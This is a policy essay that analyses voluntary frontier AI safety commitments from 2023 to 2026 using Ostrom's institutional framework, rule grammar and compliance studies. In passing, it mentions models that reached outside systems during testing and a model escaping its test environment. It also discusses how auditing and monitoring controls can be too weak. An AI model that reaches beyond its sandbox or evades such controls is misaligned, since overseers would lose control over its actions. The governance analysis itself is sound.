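# Designing enforceable rules for voluntary frontier AI safety commitments

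## Pledges, rules and the framework for analysing them

Voluntary frontier AI safety commitments are public promises by frontier AI companies, which train AI models at or near the most capable level available at the time. The promises address severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Companies made some of them jointly at government events, such as the White House event in July 2023 and the Seoul summit in 2024. Others take the form of a safety framework, a company's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do at set risk levels. No law required these promises, and most don't specify a monitor, a penalty or a judge.

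A pledge is a company's public promise that carries no stated consequence for breaking it. A compact is an agreement among several companies in one industry to follow common rules. Much of the practical difficulty lies in getting from pledges to a compact that companies still keep when doing so costs them real money. This problem is an old one outside computing. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, spent decades with colleagues at Indiana University studying how farmers, fishers and forest users bind themselves to shared rules. They developed the Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) framework to analyse such arrangements, and it also works for companies.

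A company that pledges "We will test our models" can keep that promise by running one test on one model, after release, with its own staff, and showing nobody the result. A compact could instead require that, thirty days before a member releases a model above an agreed size, a tester approved by the other members run the agreed tests and send the results to the compact's office. A member that released the model without those results would pay a fixed share of its first-year revenue from the model. People could still disagree about what counts as a release or who gets to approve the testers, but they would be disagreeing about specific terms.

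### Why rivals need rules

Each company gains from moving faster, while all of them share the harm from an accident. The ecologist Garrett Hardin described this problem in 1968 using the example of an open pasture. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) restates his argument that a herder who adds an animal gets the whole benefit but bears only a fraction of the damage, so every herder overgrazes. Pollution is a closer comparison for AI, because the companies add to a danger instead of using up a resource. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (Zhou and Ianchenko, 2026) studies such "negative commons" in electronic waste and in faulty code sent to Linux, the open-source operating system. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five equal companies, that each loses 10 through delay if it runs a safety test, and that each skipped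 test adds an expected harm of 30, shared equally among the five. A company that skips the test avoids the loss of 10 and bears 6 of the added harm, so it comes out 4 ahead whatever the others do. But if all five skip it, each bears a harm of 30 to avoid a loss of 10, which leaves it 20 worse off than if all had tested.

Irrigators lose their own crops when the canal runs dry, but much of the harm from a serious AI accident would fall on people outside the industry. To that extent, even five companies in perfect agreement would settle on too little testing.

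### The IAD framework, step by step

The framework is a list of things to look for. Ostrom (2011), in *Background on the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework*, distinguishes it from theories, which make assumptions about how the parts behave, and from models, which make those assumptions precise enough to yield predictions. An analyst can use the framework to find that a pledge has no judge, but needs evidence to determine whether a judge would help.

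An invented example, based on the questions Ostrom posed to analysts of irrigation and fishing, can illustrate the whole framework. Forty farm households draw water from one canal. In the dry season, the households near the head of the canal can take as much as they like, and the fields at the tail go dry.

The analyst begins with the action situation, the setting in which participants in given roles choose actions that jointly produce outcomes. In the canal example, it is the nightly decision whether to open one's gate out of turn. The analyst describes the situation using seven items: who the participants are, what positions they hold, what actions they can take, what outcomes can follow, how much control each has over the choice, what each knows, and what costs and benefits attach to the results. Whether the situation will recur also matters, because a household that expects to share the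 canal for thirty years has reasons for restraint that a tenant in a final season lacks.

The next part of the framework covers the conditions around the situation. Physical conditions include how much the canal leaks and whether a farmer at the tail can see the gates at the head. Community conditions include whether the households are kin, whether they trust one another, and what happened in the last drought. The remaining conditions are the rules that people actually follow.

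These factors produce patterns of behaviour and then outcomes, which the analyst judges by stated criteria. Ostrom's list includes efficiency, whether those who benefit also pay, accountability, and whether the arrangement can adapt to shocks. Outcomes can in turn affect the situation that produced them. After a bad year, for example, the households may meet to change the rota. This moves them from the operational level, where people act under given rules, to the collective-choice level, where they make the rules. At the constitutional level above that, people decide who may take part in rule-making. Ostrom noticed that people often switch levels without realising it, as when a boss and an employee stop doing a task and start discussing how to do it in future.

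### Seven types of rule

Ostrom sorted rules by the part of the action situation that each one changes. Seven parts give seven types.

Position rules create roles, which on the canal are member, guard and chair. Boundary rules set who may or must enter a role and how they leave it. A household becomes a member by owning land beside the canal and paying an entry fee, and it gives up its water when it sells the land. The members elect a guard every year.

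Choice rules cover what the holder of a role must, may or must not do. A member may open its gate only on its own night, and the guard must walk the canal every night. Aggregation rules determine how separate decisions combine into one. Changing the rota requires a two-thirds vote of the members, while closing the main gate in an emergency requires the guard and the chair to agree.

Information rules govern who must, may or must not tell what to whom. The guard must post each night's gate openings on a board and keep the patrol hours secret. Payoff rules attach rewards and penalties to actions and outcomes. A household that takes water out of turn owes a day's labour the first time and loses a turn the third time. The association excuses the guard's household from cleaning the canal in return for the patrols.

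Scope rules limit which outcomes are allowed, whatever actions led to them. For example, a scope rule might require that the water at the tail of an irrigation canal not fall below a painted mark. People easily confuse scope rules with choice rules, such as a rule that each household may draw water only on its own night. Every household could follow that choice rule and the water could still fall below the mark.

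In *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, Ostrom (2005) gave each type of rule a basic verb as an initial help in sorting rules. Applying these verbs to the testing promise reveals a gap in every row.

| Rule type | Basic verb | Left open by "We will test our models" |
|---|---|---|
| Position | be | Whether anyone outside the company has a role, such as tester or judge |
| Boundary | enter or leave | Who qualifies as a tester, and whether the company can drop the promise |
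| Choice | do | Which tests, on which models, before or after release |
| Aggregation | jointly affect | Whose agreement a release needs |
| Information | send or receive | Who sees the results, including the bad ones |
| Payoff | pay or receive | What the company loses by not testing |
| Scope | occur | Which results rule out a release |

The rule types are conceptually distinct but interact in practice. Ostrom gives the example of the taxi medallion, a permit that New York requires before a cab can pick up passengers on the street. It is a boundary rule, but by limiting the number of cabs the city also raises drivers' returns and lengthens passengers' waits. The rules in an AI compact would interact too. A heavy fine (payoff) does little if nobody outside the company sees the test results (information), and strict disclosure may drive companies out if they can leave without penalty (boundary).

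Qiu, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *From Collaboration to Regulation*, used the seven types to code 109 governance documents from PyTorch, TensorFlow and Paddle, three open-source software projects for building AI models. They found 17 recurring themes, each of which fit one of the seven types. Rules about how to do the work, such as how to submit code, generally appeared early, and the projects revised them often. Many rules about who holds authority appeared later and changed less. If AI companies follow the same pattern, their documents would probably describe testing procedures long before mentioning judges, but three software projects are weak evidence for this guess.

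### Rules in form and rules in use

Qiu and colleagues read documents, which contain rules in form, meaning what the text prescribes. Rules in use are those that participants actually follow and enforce. Ostrom's practical test for finding rules in use is to ask which rules people would refer to if they had to justify their actions to fellow participants. On the canal, the association's book may prescribe a day's labour for taking water out of turn. If the guard never reports a relative, the rule in use is that the guard's relatives take what they want, and everyone on the canal knows it. Conversely, many rules in use are unwritten, and some are so habitual that people do not think of them as rules.

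Language widens the gap because a rule works only while those who apply it agree on what its words mean, and changes in technology alter the events those words have to cover. Elinor Ostrom took this point from the political scientist Vincent Ostrom, who wrote that rules are not "self-formulating, self-determining, or self-enforcing". The problem is acute in AI. "Test" may mean a set of exam questions when a company signs a pledge, but a few years later the model may be an agent that works unsupervised for days. The company can still keep to the letter of its promise by using the old exam.

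### How a promise differs from a rule

The seven types classify rules by what they are about, but they do not show whether a given sentence is a rule. For that purpose, *A Grammar of Institutions* (Crawford and Ostrom, 1995) proposed a way to parse statements about how people behave or should behave. The version in Ostrom's 2005 book has five components.

| Component | Meaning | A village rule | The testing promise |
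|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Whom the statement covers | All villagers | "We", the company |
| Deontic | May, must or must not | Must not | "Will", heard as "must" |
| Aim | The action or outcome | Let animals trample the irrigation channels | Test the models |
| Conditions | When and where | None stated, so always | None stated |
| Or else | The assigned consequence of not complying | The owner of the animals pays a fine | Missing |

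A statement with all five parts is a rule. Without the "or else", it is a norm, like the notice on a shared microwave telling users to clean up their own mess. Without the deontic as well, it is a shared strategy. For example, when a call drops, the person who placed it rings back, as both people expect, though nobody has to.

Read literally, "We will test our models" is only a strategy, because "will" reports an intention and a company may change its plans. It becomes a norm when the company publicly promises it and everyone, including the company, treats testing as something the company ought to do. Most pledges go no further. A safety framework usually fills in the conditions much more fully, with risk levels and a response at each level. Those responses are part of the aim, though readers can mistake them for an "or else". "If the model reaches this level, we will pause" describes what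 the company promises to do, but not what happens to the company if it doesn't pause.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the White House and Seoul commitments, together with the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as "failing" on accountability. The companies write the commitments, define the risks, choose the evaluation criteria and revise the text on their own. The commitments give no outside institution the power to delay or withdraw a model.

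Deontics also cause problems, especially "may". A rule that outside testers "may" examine a model gives them permission to do so. Ostrom, following the economist John R. Commons, points out that permission becomes a right only when another rule gives somebody a duty to honour it. Here, the company would need a duty to give the testers access.

Ostrom conceded that the line between norms and rules has a grey area, around the moment when a norm becomes a rule. *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008) goes further, arguing that outside pure routine one can always assume some "or else", since people who break norms expect to suffer for it somehow. That seems right as a description of social life. The distinction still holds for someone drafting a compact, because in Ostrom's definition the consequence is institutionally assigned, meaning that somebody fixed it in advance, and nobody fixes a week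 of bad press in advance. The grammar can also be applied to real legal drafting. Basurto, Kingsley and colleagues were the first to code legislation with it, using two American laws.

### What a bare promise can do

Norms do affect behaviour, and Ostrom's way of putting them into a formal model shows roughly when. Her Snatch Game has two households. The first decides whether to put goods out for exchange, and the second can trade or simply grab them. If the second cares only about goods, it grabs, and the first, foreseeing this, offers nothing. A norm against snatching changes the second household's payoff from breaking it to

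u = π − δ

where π is the material payoff and δ is the cost of having broken the norm. Part of δ is internal, such as guilt, and part is external, such as a damaged reputation. In Ostrom's example snatching brings five extra units, so trade happens only if δ is above five. A weaker norm changes nothing.

The same inequality applies to a company with a pledge. The company has reason to keep the pledge while δ exceeds the gain from breaking it. That gain is smallest in quiet times and largest when a rival is about to release a better model. The external part of δ is also zero if nobody finds out about the breach.

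Laboratory evidence on promises is more favourable than this might suggest. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), describes experiments in which eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that paid less as more people used it. The group would have earned the most by putting a total of 36 tokens into the shared resource. Game theory predicted 64, and the subjects put in even more. When the experimenters let a group talk face to face between rounds, Ostrom reports that overuse fell and joint earnings rose, even though nothing said could be enforced and theory predicted that talking would make no difference.

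Eight people in a room are a favourable case, though. Ostrom notes that outcomes in the field usually improve only with repeated meetings, not after just a few. People also differ in how much weight they give a norm, and in her 2005 book she warns that cooperation can collapse when people who would cooperate if others did are grouped with too many who would not. A pledge signed by several rival companies is likewise at risk if its least committed signatory does not cooperate.

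### What makes a promise enforceable

A promise is enforceable to the extent that someone else can make the promiser worse off for breaking it, or compel the promiser to keep it. This pressure can come from reputation, peers, contract or law.

Norms are enforced through reputation. Customers, employees and investors think worse of a company that breaks its word, and some act on that opinion. But they have to learn of the breach first, and none of them has a duty to respond.

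Peer enforcement starts when the members of a compact agree on a penalty and assign someone to impose it, which gives the promise its "or else". Peers do punish one another under arrangements they organise themselves. In every self-organised irrigation and fishing system in the case studies behind Ostrom's Nobel lecture, users watched one another and penalised rule-breakers locally. None relied on the "grim trigger" of game theory, where a single breach ends cooperation for good. Penalties among peers can still be severe. Zhou and Ianchenko recount how the leaders of Linux banned every contributor with a University of Minnesota email address in 2021, after researchers there had submitted bugs on purpose, and moved to undo the university's earlier contributions.

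If a company breaches a contract, the other party can go to a court or an arbitrator, who can award damages or order performance. The terms must be definite enough for an outsider to apply, and usually only the parties can sue, which excludes most of the people an AI accident would hurt. Legislation gives a public authority the power to fine companies or forbid conduct, and it also applies to companies that never signed anything.

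These forces often work together. A contract, for example, depends on courts that both sides hope never to use. With all of them, what is written can also differ from what is done. If a compact provides for expulsion but its members have let several breaches pass, a company deciding whether to skip a test will go by what the members did.

### Eight design principles

Ostrom had hoped to find the particular rules that make self-governance succeed. The case studies defeated the plan. They contained 27 different boundary rules and 112 choice rules, and the ones that went with success varied too much from place to place. So she looked for broader regularities, present in the arrangements that had lasted and absent in those that had failed. She published eight in 1990, and Garrido-Merchán restates them along these lines:

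1. Clear boundaries: everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it.
2. Fit with local conditions: limits on use suit the place and match what each user contributes.
3. Collective choice: most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Monitoring: those who watch the users and the resource are users or answer to users.
5. Graduated sanctions: penalties start small and rise with the seriousness or repetition of a breach.
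6. Conflict resolution: users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. Right to organise: outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make rules.
8. Nested enterprises: in large systems, several layers of organisation share the work of governing.

Ostrom later regretted the name "design principles". The farmers and fishers she studied had no such principles in mind, and she thought "best practices" might have confused fewer readers. Later tests of the principles have been mostly favourable, and they too concern shared natural resources. Zhou and Ianchenko find that the same eight principles tend to appear where people successfully limit a shared harm, but they study only two cases, and neither is a group of rival companies.

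The fourth principle is harder to apply to AI than the others. An irrigation guard is accountable to the irrigators, whose crops die if the guard is lax. A monitor accountable only to AI companies would answer to those who gain from lax monitoring, while most of the people an accident would harm are not party to the compact.

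## What frontier AI companies have promised, rule by rule

Between July 2023 and December 2026, frontier AI companies signed five joint safety texts, most at a government's invitation. OpenAI and Anthropic signed all five. Other companies signed only some, so the promises in force differ by company. The later texts create more roles than the earlier ones, and one now has deadlines, but none of the five is known to carry a penalty.

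### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI is not among the sixteen, and neither is any Chinese company. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out the eight commitments, which come to this:

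1. Red-team models, meaning have people inside and outside the company attack them to find dangerous behaviour.
2. Share information about dangers, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with governments and other companies.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them.
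6. Publish reports on what models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests.
7. Research the risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy.
8. Use AI on society's greatest challenges, and help students, workers and citizens to adapt.

The July version covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. In September the White House changed the comparison to the signing company's own most advanced model. A company that trails the leaders would therefore have to test its best model yet under the September wording, whereas under the July wording it could release that model without any required testing. Under either wording, a new model that only equals the company's previous best is exempt, however dangerous it turns out to be.

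The companies meant to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The commitments have lasted longer than the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded.

The commitments contain almost nothing about how companies should decide whether to release a model. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the companies promised to release model weights "only when intended" but didn't explain how they would decide. The companies also didn't specify how red-team results would affect a launch. The commitments don't require a senior manager to see those results before launch or outside experts to test the final version of the model.

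### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies signed the next text in May 2024, at a summit hosted by the British and South Korean governments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. Apple, Nvidia and the Chinese company DeepSeek were not among the first sixteen.

The signatories at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised to consider outside evaluators' results "as appropriate". Each company decides what is appropriate, so one that trained a model for months without testing it and ran a single assessment in the week before launch could plausibly argue that it had kept its promise.

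The main advance over 2023 is that each signatory promised to publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, the levels at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not bring the model's risk below the threshold. This is the first of the joint texts under which a test result is supposed to stop a release.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

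Reporters have used two names for the text of 29 September 2026. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* call it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The date and the six signatories match, as do the four layers of control in the fuller accounts, so both names refer to one document, "the Accord" for short.

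Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Trump AI accord alongside President Trump. (xAI is part of SpaceX, and some later reports list SpaceX as the signatory.) Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch where the other executives agreed the text. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, and then circulated the first draft. Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support among the guests.

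The Accord calls on each company to put four layers of control in place:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend) during training and deployment. The areas include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
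2. **An internal team.** The company empowers a team to check that the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended, and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor.** The company partners with an independent auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the same controls are working as intended.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work, receives reports from the teams and auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

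The clause about hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed cases in which their models reached outside systems during testing, as Mascellino notes.

The internal team, the auditor and the board committee all check the internal controls, so the structure can be no stricter than those controls. The company decides what the controls are for. Suppose a company sets its monitoring software to flag only the crudest attempts to get help with a chemical weapon. An honest auditor could find that the software flags exactly those attempts and report that the controls work as intended. The clause gives the auditor no standard for judging the controls too weak.

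The auditor reports to the board committee, and no clause in the published accounts requires the report to be shared with a government, a customer or another signatory. The public would therefore have to rely on the board's account of the findings, although the signatories declared that the four layers would give the public confidence in the technology.

Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump compared the Accord to "a constitution". In the IAD framework, constitutional rules determine who may take part in making other rules. The Accord has the beginnings of such rules, since the companies agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. But the reported text includes no rule for how the companies would adopt a standard if one of them objected, or whether that company would have to follow it.

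The September text had no dates. The White House has since set up a task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). In early December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of its board committee.

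These dates are an improvement because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has announced an auditor. But they do less to regulate the audit itself. The company must announce its auditor a month before it must have standards to audit against, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing the audit.

### One clause in the grammar of institutions

The external auditor clause is the Accord's most concrete promise and the closest to outside enforcement. Crawford and Ostrom's grammar divides it as follows.

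| Component | The auditor clause | Filled in? |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Companies that train and deploy frontier models | Mostly: six signatures settle who is bound, but the reported wording has no test for which models are "frontier" |
| Deontic | The companies are "committed to doing this" | Yes, if a commitment amounts to a "must" |
| Aim | Partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work as intended | Yes, but the company sets the intention |
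| Conditions | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 | Partly: no date for the findings, no schedule for repeat audits and no link to a model's release |
| Or else | None | No |

Whether the Accord's demands are requirements or recommendations is less clear than it looks. Mascellino reports them with "should", while Webindia123 uses "must" and "mandates", though both were describing the same page. In a dispute, a company would presumably prefer to read them as recommendations.

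The clause has no "or else", so it is a norm. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", which fits a norm, and Duball found that the White House had announced no means of enforcement. In Ostrom's formula, the Accord may raise δ, what a company loses by breaking a norm, because six company chief executives or presidents signed it in public beside Trump. A company might also reasonably fear his displeasure. But nobody specified in advance what he would do about a missed audit, or who would decide that a company had missed one.

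The board committee's duty to ensure that the company fixes its problems is also an aim. If the auditor finds a fault and the committee does nothing, the Accord sets no consequence for anyone.

### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Two European initiatives followed within about ten weeks. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

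The alerts are the more interesting promise because when a model at one company escapes its test environment, other companies can learn from the case before their own models do the same. The absence of Google and Meta, two large developers, makes this warning system less useful to everyone.

The Dumfries House Principles came in early December, two months after King Charles III invited AI developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit that holds conferences on British-American relations, drafted the ten principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta and xAI are not on that list, but it is partial. Under the principles, developers are to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design"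 and keep humans in control of them. Other principles cover the environment, fairness and human dignity. LaCasse says it is unclear how binding the principles are.

Microsoft's choices show how hard it is to infer a company's attitude from one missing signature. It signed in 2023, in Seoul, in Paris and at the King's invitation, but declined the Accord, which has the most specific auditing duties. It may have objected to those duties, the politics of the event, or a competitor's draft, but the public record does not show which.

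### The five texts against the seven rule types

In the table below, "specified" means an outsider who knew the facts could tell whether a company had complied. "Vague" means the text addresses the matter but leaves the substance to the company's judgement. The markings for the two European texts are based on news accounts, and "none reported" means they describe no such rule.

| Rule type | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Accord 2026 | Paris Call 2026 | Dumfries House 2026 |
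|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Vague | Vague | Specified | Vague | None reported |
| Boundary | Vague | Absent | Vague | None reported | None reported |
| Choice | Vague | Vague | Vague | Vague | Vague |
| Aggregation | Absent | Absent | Absent | None reported | None reported |
| Information | Specified for public reports, otherwise vague | Specified for publishing a framework, otherwise vague | Specified inside the company, absent outside it | Vague | Vague |
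| Payoff | Absent | Absent | Absent | None reported | None reported |
| Scope | Absent | Vague | Vague | Absent | Vague |

Another reader could reasonably rate several of these cells one step higher or lower. The aggregation and payoff ratings are the hardest to dispute, because no signatory needs anyone else's agreement to release a model and the text sets no penalty for breaking a promise.

The Accord scores best on positions because it creates an internal team, an auditor and a board committee in every company. All of them belong to the company or work for it. The Accord's boundary rules are vague because they include no test for "independent", so it is unclear whether a former employee, or a firm that earns most of its income from the company, could serve as the company's auditor.

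*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* borrows criteria for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens that are useful for reading such a table. Somebody must be able to observe what a company does, demand an explanation, and impose consequences. Under the Accord, the board committee probably has all three powers over the company's own managers, but nobody has them over the board. The board is there to protect shareholders, who would bear only part of the harm from a serious accident.

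Information rules can also fail because they are secret, even if they are precise. In August 2026, officials and the main AI companies agreed at the White House on a separate voluntary framework for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government has not made the framework public. It may contain exact tests and deadlines, but outsiders cannot check whether a company follows rules they have never seen.

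### How missing thresholds empty the other rules

A risk threshold is a scope rule. It might forbid releasing a model that gives a beginner more than a certain amount of help with a weapon. Choice rules depend on the threshold because it determines when the company must call in outside testers, add safeguards or stop. If the threshold has no content, nothing triggers these duties.

In a hypothetical case, two companies run the same test, in which volunteers without scientific training try to plan a hazardous laboratory procedure. The success rate is 10 percent without a model and 30 percent with either company's new model. The first company delays its release for three months to add safeguards, while the second releases its model immediately.

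Under the 2023 commitments, both companies kept their promise, because both tested. Under the Accord, both monitored a biosecurity risk, and both may have auditors who confirm that the monitoring works. Under the Seoul commitments, compliance depends on what each company wrote in its own safety framework. If the second company set its threshold at 40 percent, it complied too, but a company that set 25 percent would have been in breach for releasing the same model. A company that sets a stricter threshold is therefore more likely to breach the Seoul commitments.

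Under a shared threshold of 20 percent, the second company would have broken the rule, and everyone with access to the test result could see that. The companies could then add a choice rule, such as requiring any member with a result above 15 percent to bring in an outside tester before going further.

The companies have a serious argument for leaving the numbers out. Nobody knows with much confidence how a score on such a test translates into real danger, and a number chosen in 2024 might have been far too strict or too lax for the models of 2026. This is a better reason to revise thresholds often than to have none, since a company deciding whether to release a model uses some threshold anyway, even if it is unwritten.

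The Accord has not yet reached this stage. According to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese technology report on the December deadlines, the signatories still have no full definition of the "key areas" that the internal controls must monitor. A company has to agree on which dangers to measure before it can set limits on them.

### What companies could show they had done

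Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive check of whether companies had kept the 2023 commitments. They could not judge from the wording whether a company had done enough, so they split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken verbatim from the text. For example, the commitment on model weights became three indicators, covering cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights.

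Two researchers separately scored each of the sixteen companies on each indicator, making 480 decisions each. They counted as evidence only what the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. They agreed on 363 decisions, or about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

Companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

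Model-weight security had the lowest average score of any commitment, at 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on it, including Meta and Nvidia. (The body of the paper also gives 22.9 percent, but only 17 fits the scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two points out of three, and two other companies can have earned only one each, for a total of 8 points out of a possible 48.) Rewards for outsiders who report flaws averaged 34 percent, with eight companies at zero.

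A zero means that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof. They also have a good reason to stay silent about model weights, since a detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help a thief. Some of the eleven may protect their weights well. Still, at least one company publicly met each of the three weight-security indicators, so companies can evidently disclose something about how they protect their weights.

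The scores can also overstate companies' performance. The highest average, 92 percent, is for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies had no model that produced either, and most of these got the points because they had nothing to mark. The eight companies with such models averaged 84 percent. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

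The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed anything. The researchers' automated search looked for actions since the start of 2023, half a year before the first companies signed, so some of the evidence may predate the commitments. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, because such reports are also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. These results are roughly what one would expect if companies mostly did what they had other reasons to do, though a single snapshot can't establish that.

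The 76 percent agreement may be the study's most useful number for anyone drafting a compact. Two careful readers applying the same criteria to the same documents initially disagreed on almost one decision in four, and the researchers name ambiguous wording as a main cause. The readers could discuss each case until they agreed, but a judge deciding whether to fine a company would have a harder time, with the company's lawyers arguing its side. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as fulfilment, and that companies report on their progress, for instance six months after signing.

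### The Frontier Model Forum and its members' scores

Five days after the July 2023 White House event, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry association. Its aims include identifying best practices and helping to "enable independent, standardized evaluations of capabilities and safety" (quoted in Ee and O'Brien). Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. At the end of 2024, Inflection was the only one of the seven original White House signatories that was not a member.

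The Forum's six members took the top six places in the study by Wang and colleagues, averaging 74 percent against 41 percent for the other ten companies. Joining the industry association may help a company keep its promises, for example through the technical reports the Forum publishes, but several other explanations fit the same numbers.

The members already differed from the other signatories before they joined. They are among the largest developers of frontier models, with staff to write the documentation that earned points. The commitments also suit them better, because some of the other signatories mostly build products on models trained by other companies and have few weights of their own to protect. All six members also signed in the first group, in July 2023, so the data can barely separate the effect of membership from whatever made a company sign early. Inflection, the only early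 signatory that stayed out, scored 37 percent, but one company is too few for a reliable comparison.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. The researchers awarded one of the 30 indicators largely for membership in a forum that shares information about risks. That indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so it can account for only about a tenth of the 34-point gap.

Wang and colleagues scored every company at a single date, and they present the link between membership and scores as a correlation. A better test would score Amazon and Meta before and after they joined in May 2024 and compare the change with the change at similar companies that did not join. It would also leave out indicators that do not apply to a company's business.

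### Checking the Seoul promises

The Seoul commitments need a different kind of check, because the main duty was to write a safety framework and then follow it. It is easy to check whether a company has written one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the companies' frameworks, and an early version covered three of them. All three set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards proved insufficient, and specified when the company would test its models. On accountability, the three companies said they intended to explore mechanisms such as oversight by a board or by outsiders.

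A company that intends to explore a mechanism does not yet have one. Even a complete framework contains only rules in form. To find the rules in use, a checker would need a case in which a model approached or crossed a threshold, and the company's record of what it did next. Under the Seoul text, a company may withhold such details from the public if releasing them would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. The company makes the initial judgement about whether this condition is met.

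## Evidence on which features make self-governance last

None of the companies' joint promises is known to carry a penalty, and the auditors that the Accord requires answer to the boards of the companies they audit. Nobody can yet test directly how much these gaps matter, because that would require comparing many AI compacts, including some that lasted and some that failed. The closest large body of evidence comes from studies of farmers, fishers and forest users, and from experiments in which people play for money.

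### Testing the principles on 77 communities

Ostrom derived the eight design principles by comparing arrangements that lasted with ones that failed, using other scholars' fieldwork. The team at Indiana University screened more than 500 case studies for the few that recorded the users, their strategies, their rules and the condition of the resource, and coded 44 groups of coastal fishers and 47 irrigation systems. Someone who already knows which arrangements lasted can find a chance pattern among them, so the principles needed a test on other evidence.

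Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies published after Ostrom's 1990 book and drew 77 separate cases from the more detailed ones. For each case they recorded whether its author reported long-term success or clear failure, and whether each principle was present. They split three of the eight principles in two, giving eleven features. Many accounts don't mention every feature, so the number of usable cases per feature ranges from 22 to 63.

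In the table, a case supports a feature if the community had it and succeeded, or lacked it and failed.

| Feature | Successes among cases with it | Successes among cases without it | Supporting cases per contrary case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 | 11.7 |
| Benefits match what each user puts in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 10.0 |
| Clear membership | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 | 5.3 |
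| Limits on use suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 | 5.0 |
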